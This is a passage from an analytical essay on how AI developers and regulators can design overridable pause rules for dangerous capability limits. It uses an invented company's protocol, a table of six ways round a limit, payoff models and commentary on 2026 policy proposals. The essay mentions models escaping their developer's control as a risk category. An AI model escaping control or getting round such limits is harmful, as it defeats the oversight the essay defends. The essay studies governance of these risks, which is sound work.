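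The next most important thing is whether the reasons are read by someone with the power to refuse. A doctor's menu choice goes into a database, and a British company's explanation goes to investors who mostly look at the share price. A bad reason doesn't stop either of them from going ahead. By contrast, a US bank regulator that wants to keep a failing bank open has to persuade the deposit insurer, which would pay for a mistake.

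Overrides also become routine when people use each one to justify the next, as they did with the Shuttle waivers, so the success of earlier ones shouldn't be enough to justify another.

Some rules shouldn't allow an override. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared how often companies gave specific reasons for not complying with a provision and how often they gave none. For three provisions, including one on the minimum number of non-executive directors, missing explanations outnumbered specific ones. They concluded that making two of these provisions compulsory would lose little. An AI developer could review its overrides the same way every year and remove the option for any limit where nobody has given a good reason to use it.

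### A protocol with hours and names

Suppose the invented company adopts presumptive escalation for its cyber limit, a score of 60 per cent on 200 hacking exercises. It has security level 2, and its rules require level 3 above the limit. Five people have roles:

- The head of evaluations declares the breach.
- The release manager applies the hold and can't lift it without a signed override.
- The chief risk officer may override. Only the board can dismiss her, and her pay doesn't depend on launches.
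- The chair of the board's safety committee must countersign.
- The chief executive may ask for an override or prolong a pause, but can't sign an override.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The head of evaluations signs a score above the limit. The release manager stops the launch and all use of the model except for testing and security work. The same notice goes to the chief risk officer, the chief executive, the safety committee and the outside evaluators. |
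| 24 | Staff must have filed any written objections to an override. The chief risk officer may sign one from now on. |
| 72 | A second team finishes the only permitted retest, on fresh exercises. |
| 96 | Without an override, the hold becomes a full pause. Further training of the model stops until outside evaluators confirm security level 3. |
| 1 hour after an override | The regulator receives the override with every objection attached. |
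| 14 days after an override | The override lapses and the hold returns. |

If the head of evaluations hasn't signed a result within 24 hours of the test ending, the release manager treats it as a breach, so nobody gains by withholding a score.

FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out five criteria for a good explanation, which adapt well to an override record. The chief risk officer would have to:

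1. name the limit and the score, and describe how the breach came about;
2. give evidence for going ahead that a stranger could check;
3. list what could go wrong, and name the person who will watch for it;
4. state when the company will meet the limit again;
5. write all of this plainly enough for a director who has never seen the test.

The safe record of earlier models may support the second item but can't be the whole of it.

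A second override of the same limit within a year, including a renewal, needs the full board's approval. A third isn't allowed, so the company must fix the test, comply, or change the limit. A new limit applies only to models not yet tested. The chief risk officer can't override a hold on publishing a model's weights, because letting the override expire can't undo the release once people have downloaded the model. If the hold itself endangers people, the security officer on duty can immediately lift the part that does so, much as reactor operators can depart from their licence in an emergency, but must tell the regulator within an hour.

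### Three alarms

**A true alarm.** Two months before a launch, the model solves 128 exercises, or 64 per cent, and it can break into hospital networks. The head of evaluations signs at noon on Monday. On Thursday, the second team's fresh exercises give 65 per cent. Nobody asks for an override, and at noon on Friday the hold becomes a full pause. The launch is delayed by the months it takes to reach security level 3. Nobody has had to persuade the chief executive that the model is dangerous, and the pause takes effect even if she has been travelling all week.

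In the false-alarm case, the score is again 128, but on Tuesday an engineer discovers that the answers to 60 of the exercises had leaked onto a public website before training. The model solved all 60 of those and only 68 of the other 140, or 49 per cent. On Thursday it also scores 49 per cent on the fresh exercises. A model whose true rate was 60 per cent would do that badly about once in 1,000 attempts, so the chief risk officer has evidence that anyone can check. She signs the override that afternoon, and the committee chair countersigns it in the evening.

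The company has lost a little over three days. Without an override, it would have had to hold back a harmless model until it reached level 3. It now has 14 days to replace the leaked exercises and repeat the official test. If it doesn't, the hold returns, so the faulty test can't go on causing false alarms that staff learn to ignore.

Suppose a true alarm comes just before a major release. The head of evaluations signs off on a score of 64 per cent at noon on Friday, and the launch is at 9 a.m. on Monday. The chief executive asks for an override on Saturday. She argues that real networks are harder than the exercises, that the last model scored 58 per cent and caused no trouble, and that a rival will launch on Wednesday.

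The first argument could be right, but nobody has tested it. The second can't be enough on its own, and the third has nothing to do with the danger. The chief risk officer refuses, and the launch time passes three hours before the retest is due. The retest gives 63 per cent, and the full pause starts at noon on Tuesday.

She might have given in and signed. The committee chair would then have had to sign too, with the head of evaluations' objection in front of him, unlike the senior Shuttle managers in 1986, who never heard about the engineers' argument. If both had signed on Sunday evening, the regulator would have known that night, before the launch. But if the chair also wanted the launch and the regulator did nothing, the dangerous model would have been available to customers for up to 14 days. The protocol makes that outcome harder to reach and more visible, but does not rule it out.

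### Is it only discretion with paperwork?

The strongest evidence for this objection is that hospital staff typed "CCCC" into the box for reasons. A form doesn't improve a decision if one person fills it in and nobody reads it. The protocol would be no better if the chief risk officer and the committee chair approved every request. The figures from hospitals, courts and annual reports are little evidence of how much a second signature helps, because in most cases one person or board could override alone.

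A default still seems to influence people who are free to ignore it. Average compliance with the eight UK provisions rose from 77 per cent in 1998 to 91 per cent in 2004, although no regulator punished companies for departing from them. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom probably contributed to the rise. US judges haven't had to follow the federal sentencing ranges since 2005, but about half of sentences still fall within them, whereas pure discretion would give judges no range to consult.

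Written explanations can also serve as an early warning. The UK companies that gave poor explanations in their annual reports went on to do worse, and an investor who had read those explanations could have profited. An AI company's override records would give its board and regulator the same kind of warning, and unlike Morrison's shareholders, they could act before the loss.

### Is it still too rigid?

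Some overrides are right. In every study that Poly and colleagues could compare, reviewers judged at least 63 per cent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, and in one study they approved all the overrides for outpatients. A developer will also meet situations it didn't foresee when it set its limits. Under the protocol, though, it can deal with a mistaken breach in one to four days and stop the mistake recurring by repairing the test.

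Good reasons for an exception may also be rarer than managers expect. Setting aside temporary reasons such as a director's resignation, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company in their sample that gave a specific reason when it stopped complying with a provision.

The FRC is concerned that many companies now treat the code as compulsory and follow provisions that don't suit them, and it regards a good explanation as better governance than box-ticking. It has also found several companies claiming full compliance when they had departed from a provision. If an AI developer treated every override as a failure, its staff might similarly find reasons not to declare a breach. The board should therefore judge the reasons for overrides as well as their number, and have outside evaluators recheck a few of the scores just under the limit.

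For the worst dangers, a pause that can be overridden may be too flexible. Poly and colleagues mention *hard stops*, alerts that a doctor can't override, as a possible way to reduce bad overrides, but warn hospitals to use them judiciously. The company could reserve them for limits on help with mass-casualty weapons. For those limits, it would start the full pause at hour 0 and resume work only after meeting the release condition.

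## Why promises to stop give way under commercial pressure

A board that adopts an override protocol can also repeal it. At the invented company, the directors could meet the night before the launch, vote to suspend the procedure and release the model without anyone signing an override. The company can make this harder, but whoever can make a rule can usually change it. Economists have studied the same problem in governments since the 1970s, and their work helps explain why people break promises they meant to keep.

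### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build there and announces that it won't pay for dams to protect people who do. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Its aims never changed, but the policy that was best in advance was no longer best once the houses were built. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*.

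The government's policy has a direct effect when it acts, and an earlier effect on people who anticipate it. The best plan takes both into account, so it chooses the policy at which

direct effect + (change in earlier behaviour × what that change is worth) = 0.

A government that decides at the last minute ignores how expectations of its policy affected people's earlier behaviour, because that behaviour is already in the past. Its decision will match the one it would have made in advance only if people don't respond to what they expect, or if their response makes no difference to the outcome.

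Kydland and Prescott stress that this failure can occur even when policymakers know the effects of each action, consider the whole future and have the right goals. It occurs because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how expectations of their actions shaped earlier decisions. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, the idea helped the two economists win the 2004 Nobel Prize and also applies to bank regulation.

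An AI developer's engineers are in a similar position to the house builders. Strong security takes months to build, and engineers who expect the model to be released on schedule whatever its test scores have little reason to finish the security before the features that customers want. When the model crosses the limit, the security isn't ready, and overriding the pause looks like the best option. If the engineers had been certain that a pause would follow, they might have finished the security in time to avoid it.

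### Rules, standards and exits that cost something

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Among limits on AI risk indicators, 60 per cent on a set of hacking exercises is a rule and "meaningful uplift" is a standard.

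Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can tell beforehand what it requires. Rules are therefore most useful for events that recur, such as the alerts from thousands of research jobs. Writing a detailed rule for a danger that may arise only once, in a form nobody predicted, could be wasted effort.

A rule can be made more detailed in advance if it catches harmless cases or misses dangerous ones, which is the usual complaint about rules. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when the lawmaker supplies the detail. The 2006 nuclear proposal, for example, set a different repair period for each system. A company whose limit keeps stopping harmless models can often write a more precise limit for the next model instead of leaving the decision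 until a breach.

Economists who study central banks have proposed a compromise between a fixed rule and full discretion. A government that wants low inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but using that right would do the government some harm. In normal times, dismissal isn't worth the harm, so the banker's policy stands. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the harm, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. The invented company's chief risk officer is meant to have the banker's role, but whether she can depends on how much overruling her would harm the company.

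### What an override has to cost

Suppose a breach means that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model will do $10 billion of damage. The company would bear $1.5 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. A pause would prevent the damage and cost $300 million. In millions of dollars:

- Society's expected loss from going ahead is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, which is more than 300, so society would pause.
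- The company's expected loss from going ahead is 0.1 × 1,500 = 150, which is less than 300, so the company overrides.

Managers can break a promise to pause without being reckless or wrong about the odds, and they may even have gained by making it. Suppose the promise was worth 50 in trust from customers and recruits, and the chance that the indicator would cross its limit was one in five. Keeping the promise would cost an extra 0.2 × (300 − 150) = 30 on average, leaving a net gain of 20. But once the indicator crosses its limit, overriding the promise saves 150, or 100 if it destroys all the trust. Customers who foresee this won't offer their trust, so a company that can't bind itself loses the gain of 20.

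Now add a penalty *F* for overriding. With *C* as the cost of the pause, *p* as the chance of harm, *H* as the total harm and *h* as the company's share of it, the company pauses when

C < p × h + F.

Society wants a pause when *C* is less than *p* × *H*. The company and society therefore agree when *F* = *p* × (*H* − *h*). In this example, *F* is 0.1 × 8,500 = 850.

| Penalty for overriding | Pause costs 300 | Pause costs 500 | Pause costs 1,200 |
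|---|---|---|---|
| None | Override | Override | Override |
| 200 | Pause | Override | Override |
| 850 | Pause | Pause | Override |
| What society would choose | Pause | Pause | Override |

A penalty of 200 makes the company pause only if pausing costs 350 or less, so it fails when the commercial stakes rise above that. With a penalty of 850, the company still overrides the pause when pausing would cost 1,200, and society would want it to.

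The right penalty depends on how strongly a breach indicates danger. If the chance of harm were only 2 per cent, society would accept a pause costing up to 200. A company facing the 850 penalty would accept one costing up to 880, so it would stay paused for false alarms that it ought to override. If outsiders notice only one override in four, a penalty of 850 deters overrides only as much as a penalty of about 212 that is always applied.

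Legal liability adjusts better automatically, because the company pays only if the harm occurs. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei, whom he quotes as saying that liability alone won't ensure safety and that regulation should supplement it.

The figures assume that a pause costs society as much as it costs the company. This overstates the cost to society if customers buy from a rival, and understates it if they lose something nobody else sells. Managers may also overestimate the cost to their company. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were trading more than 8 per cent higher on the day the company announced its six-week delay. This is weak evidence, because Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock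 that day.

### When a rival keeps going

Suppose the 500 in the table is what a pause costs when a rival doesn't pause. The delay itself costs 100, and customers worth 400 move to the rival. If both companies pause, each loses only the 100. The rival's model is equally dangerous, so each company that releases has an expected loss of 150. The company's results are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival releases |
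|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −100 | −500 |
| Company releases | +250 | −150 |

Each company does better by 350 if it releases, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and lose 150 each, although both would do better if both paused. A pause by only one company may also do little good, since attackers could use the rival's model instead. If both faced a penalty of more than 350 for releasing, both would pause and neither would pay it. This is the main reason for making a stopping rule apply to the whole industry.

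A company can instead promise to pause if its rivals do. In the table, such promises would work if each company could immediately see what the other was doing. If one company released, its rival would stop pausing, and the company that released would end up with −150 instead of −100.

Promises that depend on what rivals do seldom bind in practice. Anthropic admits that it will often not know how careful its rivals are, and one careless company is enough to release all the others from their promises. If a company has five rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the required standard, the chance that all five meet it is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In June, Tech Trenches wrote that an Anthropic commitment to slow down only if every rival slowed down was "a pledge that never has to be kept".

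Anthropic made a similar point about the whole industry that month. Scientific American reports that the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles, and said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some forms of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

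He also argues that a careful company can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for his argument. But evaluators cost far less than a pause, and no rival is known to have matched the six-week delay.

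The fear of handing over the lead is often about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might barely change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the case against a national rule, but an American company that pauses alone could still lose its lead to an American rival a few months behind.

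### Six ways round a limit

The model so far gives managers two choices, to pause or to override openly. The earlier cases show six others.

| Way round | Earlier case | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | JPMorgan raised its value-at-risk limit during a breach | Apply a new limit only to models that nobody has tested yet |
| Change the measure | Silicon Valley Bank assumed that depositors would stay longer | Calculate the old and new measures side by side, and act on the worse one until the breach ends |
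| Reclassify the event | NASA gave a foam loss an "action" instead of calling it an anomaly | Let someone without a launch date to meet classify events, and keep the earlier class for repeats |
| Delay declaring a breach | Davis-Besse's owner put off the inspection that would have found the leak | Treat a missing result as a breach after a fixed date |
| Widen an exemption | Anthropic excluded some insiders from a security standard eight days before activating it | Make new exemptions wait until the next model, and have an outsider check their use |
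| Rewrite the policy | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Require notice, and an outside body's consent to any weakening |

Managers will tend to choose the cheapest option. Suppose openly overriding the limit costs a company 850, while rewriting the policy costs 50 in bad publicity. The company will rewrite the policy whenever a pause would cost more than the rewrite. A heavier penalty for overrides doesn't help until the other ways to avoid a pause cost about as much.

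Companies can have honest reasons for all six, as Anthropic probably did when it relaxed its threshold for self-copying models in 2024, so most of the countermeasures postpone a change instead of forbidding it. If a higher limit is correct, it will still be correct for the next model. The delay may hold up the current model unnecessarily, but in that case the company can use a written override, which leaves a record.

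It is hardest to prevent a company from escaping its promise by rewriting the policy, because its safeguards against this are part of the same policy and can be rewritten too. A company can bind itself a little more tightly by putting the rule in its charter, so that changing it requires a shareholder vote, or in a contract with a customer who can sue. Otherwise, the restraint has to come from the law.

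### Who should hold the power to override

The chief executive knows the most about the model and the market, but also feels the whole commercial cost of a pause. Good intentions don't remove this conflict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In the numerical example, even a sincere chief executive would override the pause if he weighed only the company's losses.

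An independent board or trust is one step further from commercial pressure. Directors can take a longer view and don't have to defend the launch date to their staff. But shareholders can sue directors or vote them out, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November. A trust with no financial stake is better placed to resist the pressure, provided the company needs its agreement to an override before the release. Anthropic's trust normally hears about decisions on the company's models after they are made.

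Embedded evaluators could see a breach almost as soon as the staff do. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The accounting firm approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed.

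Another difficulty is that, according to Mowshowitz, companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators therefore seem better suited to checking facts, such as whether a hold is in place or a test has finished, than to deciding whether to allow an override. Checking is still important, because an override cannot be penalized if nobody learns of it.

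A regulator loses no sales when a company pauses, and can apply the same rule to every company. But it knows less than the company. It may be too cautious, because it may be blamed for a disaster but not for a useful product that arrives late. Or it may give way to the industry, as the NRC did over Davis-Besse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he thinks this is "better than trusting the companies" to weigh risks and benefits in the public interest.

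No single party has all the information, independence and authority needed to decide on an override. A workable division might have the company's risk officer propose the override, evaluators confirm the facts, and the regulator decide for the most dangerous models.

### Turning promises into law

California's SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the example, a single fine of that size would change the company's decision only if the pause cost between $150 million and $151 million. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the scale used in the EU's AI Act, would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion of turnover, enough to make it accept a pause costing up to $450 million.

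A legal duty to keep promises also gives a company's lawyers a reason to limit what it promises. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has also issued a separate compliance document. If the legal duty covers only those documents, a company could break the pause promises in its main policy without breaking the law. The law makes it riskier for a company to depart quietly from its promises, but the company can still rewrite them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

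The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, has less force. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think it is enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

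Anthropic had already been lobbying for a law. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

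Under this draft, the government would have to prove its case before it could stop anything. Tech Trenches adds that only the Commerce Department could bring the case, before a federal judge in Washington. It is unclear whether a one in ten chance of $10 billion in damage would count as an imminent risk. Regulators who had to show that it did could face the same problem the NRC faced over Davis-Besse in 2001.

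In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for more than the leaked bill does. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". He also proposes capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. The blog Tech Trenches treats the leaked bill as a guide to what Anthropic wants. That may be right, but a company may also ask for less than it wants in a draft that it hopes Congress will pass.

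The essay's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

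The legal wait would apply to every company at the frontier, so no company would lose customers by being the only one to obey it. In Amodei's wording, the agency could use its discretion to lengthen the wait, much as US bank regulators may treat a bank as weaker than its capital ratios indicate. Like the 14-day version, the legal wait would start without anyone declaring a breach, but people could still dispute which models and research it covers.

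Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Its estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and for the waiting periods it assumed that companies would apply them throughout the period of rapid automation.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
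| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He supports the legal wait but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make progress depend on safety cases. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

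Others reject the proposal from opposite sides. Tech Trenches argues that a large, newly listed company can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait but a smaller competitor can't, and notes that the essay names no bill or sponsor for the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would leave no override to abuse, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful, and developers would have a strong incentive to say that theirs were not.

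On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals, and that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. The table of two rivals shows the same problem, and shared limits would address it if somebody enforced them.

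OpenAI suggests tracking progress by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it, so disputes over the score should be rarer than with most capability tests. But how well a model predicts text is only loosely related to how dangerous it is, and perplexity doesn't measure its safeguards.

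OpenAI's statement sets no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches points out. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first outline, and Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. But if companies expect to revise a limit, raising it (the first of the six routes listed) is part of the design. Someone other than the developers would need to control the revisions.

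### The case for discretion

The people who write a rule know less than the people who will be there when a limit is crossed. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) studies a central bank that has private information about the economy. A strict rule stops the bank from using that information, while full discretion lets it give in to temptation. They find that the bank should have less discretion the stronger the temptation is, and none if it is strong enough. Orphanides (1999) likewise finds that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

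AI managers often have information that no rule could include. They may know that test answers have leaked, or that a model has started behaving strangely in a way no indicator measures. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work after the incidents of July 2026, although none of their limits required it. A company that relied only on rules might have felt safe because it had broken none of them.

Pauses also harm people outside the company. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he hopes, people could die because of a needless delay of several months, and a rule based only on a model's dangers will require pauses too often. A strict rule can also do harm if it binds only the most careful company and leaves the others to develop the most advanced models.

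It may be too early to choose the rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that nobody yet agrees on what pacing AI development would mean in practice, and that every proposed mechanism has flaws. A government or company that keeps its discretion for now can adopt a rule when it knows more, whereas a bad law may be hard to repeal. But Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI down sooner or later, and warns that they will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a better one by then.

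Discretion can also work. A company that repeatedly stops when it should can earn trust, and the fear of losing that trust discourages it from overriding. But this holds only if the lost trust is worth more than the launch and outsiders can tell a good override from a bad one. In the numerical example, the trust was worth 50 and the override saved 150, so the fear of losing trust would not have been enough.

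The temptation also grows as a launch approaches, so the finding by Athey and colleagues suggests giving managers less discretion nearer the date. Managers could still decide when to test, which safeguards to build and whether to stop for reasons that no rule covers, but they could not choose to continue past a limit just before a release. A company can wait until it knows more before adopting the rule, but it has to adopt it before a model crosses the limit, because afterwards it will have the same reasons to refuse the rule as to refuse the pause.
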